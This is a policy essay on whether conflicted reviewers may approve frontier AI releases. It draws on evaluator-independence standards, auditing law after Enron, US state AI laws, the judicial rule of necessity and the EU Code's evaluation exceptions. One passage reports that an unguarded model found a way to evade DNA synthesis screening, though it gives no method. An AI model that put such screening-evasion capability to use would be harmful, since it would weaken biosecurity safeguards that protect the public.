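The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is the best-known attempt to set a minimum standard. The Forum, which is also behind AEF-1, published it as an open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate their potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator's organisation, which should have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

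| Condition | Accenture, at Anthropic | METR | An employee of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs it | Meets it | Meets it | Fails, because she works under the developer's direction |
| No other significant business with frontier developers | Fails, because it promotes Anthropic's tools | Appears to meet it | Fails, if her job and her shares count as business |
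| No payment or reward contingent on findings | Appears to meet it | Meets it on its stated policy | Her salary may meet it, but a launch bonus would not |

Accenture clearly fails only the second condition, though it is less certain whether it meets the third. Nobody has reported a term that ties Accenture's pay to its findings, but Anthropic funds the work directly and may lose interest in a programme that keeps embarrassing it. The letter's signatories foresaw this problem and called, in a separate point, for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after unflattering results.

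METR passes on all three, since free access and unpaid advice are not commercial business. It does worse on editorial control, which the letter also requires, because OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June. Developers may have become more flexible since then. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. If Anthropic treats Accenture's Faculty as a new firm, Accenture fails on editorial control too.

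The signatories wrote the conditions for outside organisations, so applying them to an employee goes slightly beyond their wording. They don't ask developers to stop using their own safety staff, and they even use senior staff's access as the standard for what evaluators should get. But if the conditions describe what makes a review credible to outsiders, an employee's approval clearly lacks that credibility.

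An evaluator could meet all three conditions while the developer pays its whole budget, provided the fee doesn't depend on the results. The evaluator could also have left the developer last month, or be funded by donations from the developer's largest investor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the organisations behind the letter have such ties. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three groups. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who signed the letter as chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" had funded their inspectors.

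Bak-Coleman takes his test of independence from METR's own conflict policy. The test is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading a full account of every potential conflict. This is a much better test than the letter's three conditions because it covers any tie, but reasonable people will differ about the answer. His charts of the connections show that ties exist, but not how strong each one is. A former job at OpenAI that ended years ago is a much weaker reason for doubt than a donor who would lose a fortune if a launch failed. He made the charts with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

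The people who proposed this rule may have conflicts of interest too. Most of the Forum's twelve members are research organisations that would like to do embedded evaluations, and the second condition rules out Accenture, a far larger rival, while leaving most of those members eligible. The condition may still be right, and Hinton and many other signatories have no evaluation business to protect. But the signatories who run evaluators had less reason to propose a rule about philanthropic money.

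### What financial auditors may not do

People who want to exclude tied reviewers often point to financial auditing, where American law already excludes tied auditors. A company that sells shares to the public must have an outside firm audit its accounts. If the auditor turns out not to have been independent, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can treat the accounts as unaudited, even if the figures were correct, and the company may have to pay another firm to repeat the work.

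The rules bar an audit firm, the staff on the audit and their close relatives from owning shares in the client. The firm may not accept a contingent fee. It may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or act as its management, because it would then be auditing its own work. The rules also bar most other business relationships with the client. If someone on the audit team leaves to become the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm can't audit that company for a year. This cooling-off period removes some of the temptation to go easy on a future employer.

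Some of these rules existed before the Enron scandal, which led Congress to extend them. Enron was a Texas energy company that hid debts in partnerships outside its accounts and reported profits it had not made. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved Enron's accounts every year. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

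Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting for audit clients, introduced the cooling-off rule, and made a committee of the client's board, rather than its executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

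Under rules like these, Accenture could not review Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's products, and an employee could not review her employer at all. METR would be a harder case because advising developers on their safety policies might count as helping to create what it later examines.

Bass's case is the most useful part of the story for AI. Andersen had an expert who saw the problem and said so, so the firm did not lack competence. He lost his role because the client could pressure Andersen, which wanted to keep the client.

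Yet auditing is a weaker precedent for exclusion than it appears. The audited company still pays its auditor, which is perhaps the most obvious tie, and the law tries only to control it. It is also hard to know how much Andersen's consulting income mattered, since $25 million a year for the audit alone was reason enough to keep Enron happy. Congress also let the board that oversees auditors exempt a firm from the ban on consulting services in a particular case if this serves the public interest.

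### How the new laws define an independent auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the clearest statutory test. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that neither California nor New York required independent audits.

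A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so a court could read the phrase narrowly, as shares and loans, or broadly enough to cover something like Accenture's planned investment in its programme with Anthropic. The audit clause has no cooling-off period. It also requires the auditor's report to describe any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, so the legislature evidently expected some conflicts to remain and chose to require their disclosure rather than exclude the people who had them.

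The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's requirements over the year rather than reviewing a particular release, and the clause doesn't require any launch to wait for the result. A developer must describe how it uses third parties in its pre-launch risk assessments and summarise how far they were involved, but the Act doesn't require those third parties to be independent. Anthropic could apparently comply while relying on Accenture before every release, as long as it hired someone else for the annual audit.

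California took a different approach in two laws that its governor signed on 9 September. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". CalMatters' digest of the law defines these organizations by their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and mentions no ties that would disqualify them. According to the digest, the agency must consult working groups on standards and criteria, so the agency may decide much of what "independent" means in practice. A much earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general write conflict-of-interest rules.

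The companion law, AB 1405, deals with auditors more directly. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Earlier versions of the bill were fairly strict. A 2025 California Legislature analysis describes a ban on audits by anyone with certain financial interests in the audited company, and the summary in LegiList's *AB 1405* includes a restriction on auditors whom the company had employed in the previous 12 months. That restriction would be stricter than anything in the letter or the Illinois audit clause, but the legislature revised the bill before passing it, so the final law may not include either provision. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as an AI auditor with a special designation, which suggests that the two laws should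 work together.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations at the federal level. They would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, which is closer to a judgement on safety than the Illinois audit is. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, describe these organisations as technical experts outside the AI companies but don't list the ties that would disqualify one. Freedman also signed the September letter and runs Fathom, which ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names as the sponsor of SB 813.

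| Law | What it sets up | Ties that disqualify | Exception for scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | A financial interest in either direction; pay that depends on results | None in the audit clause |
| California SB 813 | State-designated verification organisations | The digest names none | The digest mentions none |
| California AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors | In earlier versions, certain financial interests and recent employment | The published summaries mention none |
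| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federally licensed verification organisations | Its supporters require only that they be outside the companies | Its supporters mention none |

The Illinois law is the only one whose wording makes clear that it has no exception. If every competent auditor had a financial interest in a developer, that developer could not lawfully hire any of them under the audit clause. For the other laws, the lack of any mention is weak evidence that no exception exists, because a waiver power may be in a single subsection or in rules that an agency writes later.

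### When no reviewer qualifies

The main objection to exclusion is that it could leave no qualified reviewers. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working for or alongside a developer, and each extra condition excludes some of them. Freedman and Hadfield reply that there is no shortage of talent, and they name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms. Their reply is reasonable if reviewers only have to meet the letter's three conditions, but it doesn't answer someone as strict as Bak-Coleman, who would probably reject METR and several of the others.

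Critics of exclusion can also point to good work by tied reviewers, but some of that work consists of objections, and the rule discounts only approvals. For example, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. It would be foolish to discard that finding because METR depends on Anthropic for access, and the rule does not require it.

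When no reviewer qualifies, the release could wait. Hashim reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer, with a general release hoped for a couple of weeks later. Hashim adds that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release, so this example shows only that a company can delay a launch without disaster.

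As long as tied approvals count, a developer loses nothing when untied reviewers are scarce, and may even prefer the shortage. If launches had to wait for an untied reviewer, developers would have a strong motive to end the shortage by paying for reviewers they don't control. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. It puts the sum at roughly $10 million to $50 million, which is about what large American companies pay for an audit and a tiny fraction of what AI developers spend on computing.

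The other option is to release the model with a plain statement that nobody independent has reviewed it. The SEC did something similar when Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left many companies without an auditor. It let them file openly unaudited accounts on time, provided that they filed audited ones about two months later.

Such a label addresses false reassurance. In the earlier example, suppose the tied reviewer still stops four of the ten unsafe models, but everyone knows that her approval is not independent and keeps up their precautions. The other six models then each do a quarter of their potential damage, for a total of 1.5 units. That is less than with no review, and even less than with the untied reviewer whom everyone trusts. The argument from false reassurance therefore counts against *presenting* a tied approval as independent, but doesn't show that developers should do without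 tied reviewers.

The example assumes that people read the label and act on it. If every frontier model carried the same warning for years, people would probably stop noticing it. A developer might also word the warning so mildly that it reassured them. Illinois bars developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. That might cover a developer that called a closely tied evaluator independent, but the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A label also gives no protection to a company like Hugging Face, which can't decline to use a model that attacks it from outside. Of the two remedies, only waiting would help with that kind of risk.

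Waiting works only if someone can insist on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions, and a missing approval may likewise achieve little if an executive is free to ignore it. Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose the public is already using a model with a serious flaw, the new version fixes it, and the only people able to check the fix work for the developer. Someone who would never count a tied reviewer's approval could demand that the developer withdraw the old model while everyone waits. That position is consistent, but withdrawal may be very harmful if hospitals or power companies have come to depend on the model. If withdrawal is impractical, refusing to count the employees' approval leaves people with the more dangerous model.

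## The view that a conflicted reviewer may act when no other can

If approval from a reviewer with a conflict of interest never counts, some releases will have to wait for a reviewer who may not exist. Courts faced a similar problem centuries ago and decided that it was sometimes better to let a judge with a personal stake hear a case than to leave it undecided. Lawyers call this the rule of necessity. A similar necessity exception for AI would let an employee or a paid contractor approve a release if no qualified reviewer without a disqualifying conflict was available.

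### Judges who ruled on their own pay

The best-known American case concerned judges' salaries. Congress had set up a formula that raised the pay of senior officials, including federal judges, every year. Between 1976 and 1979 it passed four laws that stopped or reduced the raise. The Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay while the judge is in office, and in 1978 thirteen federal judges sued. Every judge who could hear an appeal, including the justices of the Supreme Court, stood to gain if the thirteen won. A federal statute required judges to withdraw from cases in which they had a financial interest.

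In *United States v. Will* (1980), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case in which they had a personal interest because no judge without one could take it. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress had written the disqualification statute on the assumption that when one judge withdrew, another would take over. If every judge had withdrawn, the plaintiffs would have had no court to go to, and the public would have had no answer to an important constitutional question. Burger quoted the jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote that a judge with a personal interest had better avoid a case if he can, but "not only may but must" decide it if nobody else can hear it. Burger traced the rule to 1430, when an English court held that the Chancellor of Oxford could judge a case in which he was a party, because there was no procedure for appointing anyone else.

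The judges won for two of the four years and lost for the other two. One of the raises they lost was 7.1%, worth about $5,100 a year to an associate justice on $72,000. This is mildly reassuring about the justices' honesty, but we can't rule out that the stake had an effect, because there were no judges without a stake to compare them with.

The courts had also tried to avoid a conflict by assigning the first lawsuit to a newly appointed district judge, who had taken office too late to have a claim for the years in dispute. He gained a stake only when the judges sued again over later years.

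The government, which would have to pay if the judges won, agreed that they should decide. It took the same position about two decades later in *Reply Brief for the United States*, where the solicitor general, Seth Waxman, argued that only the Supreme Court could reconsider one of its own precedents on judges' pay. So the side with the most to fear from the judges' bias wanted them to hear the case. The people whom a dangerous AI model would harm have not agreed to let a conflicted reviewer decide.

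### Limits on the rule

Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, quotes an appeals court's summary of the rule: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Taken alone, this principle is alarming, because a company could make one reviewer's tie acceptable by giving the same tie to all the others.

The main limit is that there must be no substitute, as in *Will*. Another is that conflicted people should take part no more than the decision requires. Under California's conflict-of-interest law for public officials, for example, an official with a financial interest may take part only to the extent legally required for a decision to be made, and the need to break a tie doesn't count. If conflicts leave a city council without a quorum, it can bring back only enough conflicted members to restore the quorum, and it may draw lots to choose them.

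Some American courts also review a decision more closely if a conflicted official made it out of necessity. This may not achieve much. In *Bias in Environmental Agency Decision Making*, Kuehn (2015) studied court cases about bias in environmental agencies and concluded that courts do not often find an agency's decision unlawful on that ground, although claims of bias had become more common over four decades.

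Courts can also refuse to apply the rule at all. In 1989 the police commissioners of Naugatuck, Connecticut, dismissed their police chief, Dennis Clisham, after hearings on charges that he had threatened and assaulted people. Dismissal needed five votes. The mayor, who had promised voters to get rid of Clisham, stepped aside, which left exactly five commissioners. One of them, Edward Mason, had been a close adviser to the mayor. Before joining the board, Mason had worked on changing the rules so that a majority could dismiss the chief, and had attended an illegal meeting where members discussed replacing him. While the hearings were going on, Mason told a reporter how much he had enjoyed a magazine article damaging to Clisham.

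The board argued that even if Mason was biased, necessity made his vote valid, because no other body could dismiss the chief and there was no procedure for replacing a disqualified member. Writing for the Connecticut Supreme Court in *Clisham v. Board of Police Commissioners of Naugatuck*, Peters (1992) rejected this argument. She wrote that it would be a miscarriage of justice to uphold the dismissal "merely because the town has not provided a procedure for replacing disqualified board members". She also noted that some courts have suggested a conflicted member could resign. In Naugatuck, the mayor would then have had thirty days to fill the seat.

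The court ordered a new hearing. Mason had died by then, and the board reheard the case in 1993, according to the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission (1994). Refusing to apply the rule delayed the decision but did not prevent it.

Peters also distinguished between kinds of bias. In an earlier Connecticut case, the court had accepted decision-makers who were merely associated with one of the parties, whereas Mason had made up his mind before he heard the evidence. By that standard, METR's reliance on free access to models is probably closer to a mere association. An executive who has already promised investors a launch date is closer to Mason.

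Rochvarg (1999) went further in *Is the Rule of Necessity Really Necessary in State Administrative Law*. He found that state agencies had used the rule liberally although it was widely recognised as unfair. He proposed that whenever someone might invoke it, the case should go to an administrative law judge from the state's central panel, a pool of judges who serve many agencies. The state would then have a substitute ready before a conflict arose and could rarely claim that it had none. For AI, this would mean a standing group of reviewers whom no developer employs or chooses. It may not be possible to assemble such a group soon, but Rochvarg's proposal would make whoever runs the system responsible for trying.

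### How governments take advice from conflicted experts

Scientific advisers resemble AI evaluators more than judges do. Any competent judge can hear most cases, but perhaps only a few specialists understand a new drug, and many of them have worked for the company that makes it.

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter in which they have a financial interest. The ban covers outside experts on advisory committees, such as those that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Section 208(b) of Title 18 of the US Code lets the official who appointed an expert waive the ban after deciding that her interest is too small to affect the integrity of her work. For a member of an advisory committee, the official can instead certify that "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest".

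This second test is looser than the rule of necessity, because the official can grant the waiver even if someone else could do the job. From 2007 to 2012, Congress required that an FDA waiver be necessary to give the committee "essential expertise", but it then dropped this condition. The FDA must still publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the committee meets.

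The rule for the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, is closer to a rule of necessity. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the Academies to make their best efforts to keep anyone with a relevant conflict off a committee, unless they promptly and publicly disclose the conflict and determine that it is "unavoidable". They must also try to keep the membership fairly balanced, so an expert from industry should sit among people with other views.

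The European Medicines Agency can give some conflicted experts a more limited role as expert witnesses, who provide information and answer questions but take no part in the committee's deliberations or vote.

| Rule | When a conflicted expert may take part | What the expert may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208(b), for US advisory committees | The need for her services outweighs the potential conflict | Whatever the waiver covers, which can include voting | The official responsible for her appointment |
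| Federal Advisory Committee Act, for the National Academies | The conflict is unavoidable and public | Serve on the committee | The Academy |
| European Medicines Agency policy | The agency wants her specialist knowledge | Inform the committee and answer questions | The agency |

Under all three rules, the body that wants the advice grants the exception. A drug company can't decide that the FDA needs an adviser whom the company also pays. If Anthropic alone decided that Accenture's conflict was unavoidable, it would be making a very similar decision.

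These experts also mostly give advice. An FDA committee can vote overwhelmingly for a drug, and the agency's own officials can still refuse to approve it. The waivers are therefore good precedents for letting conflicted evaluators test models and report what they find, which even someone who rejects every tied approval would allow. They are much weaker precedents for letting those evaluators approve the release. (How generous the waivers should be also depends on whether advisers with ties vote differently, which researchers have studied.)

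### What happens under the EU Code when a search fails

The European Union has a rule for AI developers that can't find an independent reviewer. It is part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments on general-purpose AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that year. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must go through the Code's risk management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model in the EU.

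Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model as part of this process. The Code defines them as people or organisations with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, who reach their conclusions free from its control. An employee doesn't meet this definition. Accenture might meet it even though it would like Anthropic to succeed, because a company of that size probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. METR could find it harder to meet if needing a developer's permission to test unreleased models counts as operational dependence. The definition also calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies", which may cover some ties that don't count as dependence.

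The Code makes two exceptions, one for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already passed, and one for developers that "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite early search efforts". Its example of such efforts is a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the condition as "reasonable efforts", which omits the important word "early". If the search fails, the developer must take into account the "potential additional uncertainty" from the missing evaluation when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

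So the Code's necessity exception lets a developer that can't find an independent evaluator proceed without an independent evaluation. The developer can't use a contractor with ties to it instead and call the result independent. It may use the contractor's findings as part of its own testing, but it must treat the independent evaluation as missing. This is much closer to the openly unaudited accounts that the SEC accepted after Andersen's collapse than to *Will*.

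This approach has the advantage of honesty, at least towards the regulator. Its weakness is that the developer judges both its own search and the size of the uncertainty. Suppose (with invented figures) that a company accepts models with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and its own tests suggest a chance of 1 in 1,500. The model still passes if the company raises that estimate by a quarter to account for the missing evaluation, but fails if the company doubles it. The Code doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to prefer the smaller one. But the EU's AI Office receives a report on the model, so it can at least question the choice.

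The timing is fairly demanding. A public call of 20 business days, followed by the 20 or more that AEF-1 describes as normal for an independent evaluation, takes at least eight weeks, so a developer that contacts evaluators two weeks before launch has not searched early enough.

### The case for carrying the rule over to AI

Anthropic came close to claiming necessity when it cited the "importance and urgency of this work", as quoted in The Straits Times, to justify paying Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. If the company had waited for governments or the industry to create a common fund, it might have gone without these evaluators for a year or more.

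The argument for hiring reviewers can also apply to relying on their approval. A developer will decide about a release whether or not anyone independent has reviewed the model. Suppose everyone who could understand the model in time has a tie. A careful review by one of them would probably find more than one by an untied person who doesn't understand the model, and certainly more than no review. If the reviewer also discloses her ties, people who rely on her approval can allow for them.

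Burger's reasoning about the purpose of the disqualification statute is the best support for this. Congress wanted to guarantee litigants a fair court, so it would have been perverse to apply the statute in a way that left them with no court. The independence of AI reviewers is likewise meant to protect the public, so insisting on it would defeat its purpose if that left the public with a more dangerous model, or with less knowledge about one.

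Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is a weak example of this argument because it rests more on urgency than on a scarcity of reviewers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic was already talking to METR and other organisations that would use their own funding, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team employee-like access. So an evaluator without Accenture's commercial ties was available for at least some of the work. METR may have had too few staff to do all of it, which would be a good reason to bring in a large company as well, but the published reports don't mention this.

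The tie was also significant. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the two companies had agreed to form a group of 30,000 people who would be trained on Claude to help Accenture's clients use it. In March 2026 Accenture also announced a security product that runs on Claude, and it had forecast that its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in a year.

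Asianet Newsable also reports that Anthropic will continue to train and release frontier models while it works with the evaluators. Some of the urgency therefore comes from Anthropic's own schedule. A company that paused its releases until better funding was in place would have less need of a conflicted evaluator, though it would face the disadvantages of pausing.

Anthropic states that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, and it hasn't claimed that a release is safe because Accenture approved it. It cites urgency as a reason to let a conflicted evaluator start work, which is much easier to defend than relying on that evaluator's approval.

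### Why a release differs from a lawsuit

When every court refuses to hear a case, someone with a legal right never gets an answer. If the judges in *Will* had withdrawn, the pay cuts would have remained in force, so they would in effect have decided for Congress. A reviewer who declines to approve a release also favours one outcome, because the model stays unreleased for now. But this is usually tolerable, since nobody has a right to a new model by a particular date, people can keep using the old one, and the reviewer can approve the release later if the evidence improves.

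The developer also benefits from the exception, because it gets to launch. That alone can't rule out the exception, since the judges in *Will* benefited from theirs. But the judges had to be paid, and nobody had created their conflict of interest in order to win the case. A developer has far more influence over whether a reviewer without a conflict is available.

A developer can create a shortage of unconflicted reviewers by setting a short deadline. An evaluator that needs 20 business days is unavailable for a launch two weeks away only because the developer chose that date. SecureBio's shortened test of Astra was a small example of a developer's timetable limiting a review.

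Contracts can have the same effect. A developer might offer so little access, or demand so much control over publication, that evaluators who care about their independence refuse the work. It could then report that it had searched and found nobody. The EU Code makes this harder by requiring adequate access for independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute says this includes access to a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

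A developer could also give paid work to every evaluator that might otherwise have reviewed it. Some divorcing spouses consult all the best lawyers in town in the same way, so that none can act for the other spouse. Hiring individual experts has a similar result, since someone who joins a developer can no longer serve as an outside reviewer and may remain conflicted for some time after leaving.

A developer may do all of this for ordinary business reasons, hiring good people because it needs them and launching quickly because its competitors do. A necessity exception that excluded only deliberate manipulation would therefore miss most of the problem, and intent would be very hard to prove.

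International law has a separate doctrine, also called necessity, that is stricter than the judges' rule. It sometimes lets a state break a treaty, but not if the state helped to bring about the situation. The International Court of Justice applied this to Hungary in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, and argued that environmental dangers had forced it to. The court held that Hungary couldn't have relied on necessity even if the dangers had been real, because its own acts and omissions had contributed to them. Peters took a similar view of Naugatuck, which had never provided a way to replace a disqualified commissioner.

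If AI reviewers followed the same approach, the developer would have to show when and how it looked for a reviewer without a conflict. If it could have found one by starting two months earlier, it would have to wait. A real shortage could still justify an exception, but the developer would need evidence of it, and that evidence could be disputed. Freedman and Hadfield deny that talent is scarce, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

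### What waiting costs

Delaying a release for review can do harm, because doctors, programmers and people who defend computer networks go without a better tool in the meantime. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of the models a conflicted reviewer approves are unsafe, and that an independent reviewer would catch half of those but isn't free for eight weeks. Waiting would then prevent a disaster in 2.5% of cases, so it is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than 40 times as much damage as the delay (1 / 0.025). The threshold is somewhat higher in practice, because the second reviewer would also block some safe models by mistake. One answer can't suit every release, because waiting may well do more harm than good for a model that writes slightly better emails, while a model that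 can break into computer networks by itself could plausibly do more than 40 times as much damage as an eight-week delay.

Developers also argue that their rivals will release anyway. This argument is quite good if a competitor's model is already public and can do everything the new one can, because the new release then adds little danger. If the new model is more capable than anything on the market, the developer is predicting that a rival will release an equivalent. The prediction may be right, and a careful company that always waits could lose its lead to a careless one. But that risk, which is roughly why Amodei wants the industry to coordinate, is a better reason to make every company wait than to accept weaker reviews from all of them.

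Even if competition justified the release, it wouldn't justify the approval, since the developer could still launch the model openly labelled as lacking one.

Urgent safety fixes are a much harder case for opponents of the exception. While a fix waits for an outside reviewer, people keep using the flawed model, and withdrawing it may be impractical. As in *Will*, refusing to decide would itself cause harm.

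The EU Code covers some of these cases with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. The developer compares the new version with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new version must have no materially different way of causing the risk in question, score no higher on relevant capability tests (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. A version that only makes a simple correction would often qualify.

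However, a model can't serve as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Discovering a very serious flaw could therefore disqualify the old version and remove the exception for the new one in an emergency, when speed matters most. The developer could then use the exception for a failed search only if it had searched early, which it would have had no time to do. A narrow necessity exception would be useful here.

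### Which releases the argument fits

The argument from necessity is most convincing when waiting harms people already exposed to a danger and the developer can reverse the release if the reviewer is wrong.

| Release | Main harm from waiting | Can the developer reverse it? | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Researchers and businesses wait | No | No |
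| A new, more capable model for the public | Users and the developer wait | Partly | Hardly ever |
| A model no more capable than those already public | The developer loses customers | Mostly | Weakly |
| Early access for people defending against a current attack | The attack continues | Mostly | Sometimes |
| A fix for a dangerous flaw in a model already in use | The flaw remains | Usually | Yes |

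The argument is weakest for open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back, so a closer review afterwards could find a mistake but not correct it. A public launch through the developer's own servers is easier to reverse, but the developer can't undo a theft or an attack that happened before it withdrew the model. For a new and more capable model, the harm from waiting is also mostly that people go without something they didn't have before.

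A model that only catches up with its rivals is less dangerous to release, which is a reason to require a lighter review. The lower risk doesn't make a conflicted reviewer necessary, because the developer can usually wait or launch without the approval.

Early access for defenders is harder to decide. If criminals are already attacking power companies, and an unreleased model can find the weaknesses they exploit, a few weeks' delay could do serious harm. A conflicted reviewer might reasonably approve access for those companies' security teams for as long as the attack lasts. Her approval shouldn't cover a general release, because the developer would still have time to find another reviewer for that.

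This view applies best to an urgent fix, because the public is already exposed to the old version and the people who wrote the correction may be the only ones who can check it in time. Their approval should at least cover no more than the emergency requires, though what other conditions it should carry is a further question. A developer might be tempted to include new capabilities in the same update, but those can wait for a reviewer without a conflict.

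## The view that ties should be graded and managed

A third view is that the treatment of a reviewer with a tie to the developer should depend on how strong the tie is. The other two views, that such a reviewer's approval should never count or should count only in an emergency, both treat the tie as a defect. A researcher whose pension fund owns a small stake in a developer and an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch both have a financial interest in the release, but hardly anyone would distrust them equally. A sensible rule could bar the engineer from approving the model, let the researcher review it once she had disclosed her pension, and attach conditions to moderate ties.

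Ties of some kind are also very common among people who can do this work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier models, and add that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. An expert who owns no shares may have worked for a developer or need its permission to test the next model. A rule that excluded all of these people would remove those with trivial ties along with those who have serious ones.

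### Impartiality as one good among several

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim that no one should judge their own case is at best half true. American public law routinely violates it. Members of Congress set their own salaries, and each chamber rules on disputed elections to its own seats. Many federal agencies investigate a company, charge it, and decide whether it broke the law.

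Vermeule argues that designers of institutions have to weigh impartiality against other goods, such as expertise and independence from rival institutions. If the president set Congress's pay, for instance, he could punish members who opposed him.

This is a good argument against an absolute rule, but a weaker case for admitting any particular tied reviewer. Members of Congress who raise their own pay must face the voters before the raise takes effect, while AI evaluators don't face elections. Anyone who wants to admit a tied reviewer therefore still has to show what that reviewer contributes that an untied one couldn't. In AI evaluation, the usual answer is better access to the model.

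### What a reviewer learns from access

For the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, without its usual guardrails. This version beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on a task about DNA synthesis screening, checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic sequences. It also found a way to evade certain screening systems, although SecureBio thought a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient. An evaluator with no relationship with OpenAI could not have run this test before launch.

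Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, but knows little about how the developer built it. At the middle level, she can see some of its internal workings and gets substantial information about it. At the highest level, she can examine everything and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access leads evaluators to raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer dangerous abilities.

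An evaluator with little access also depends on the developer for information, even if she has no other ties to it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels. An auditor at the highest level, which nobody can reach yet, could rule out significant deception by the company.

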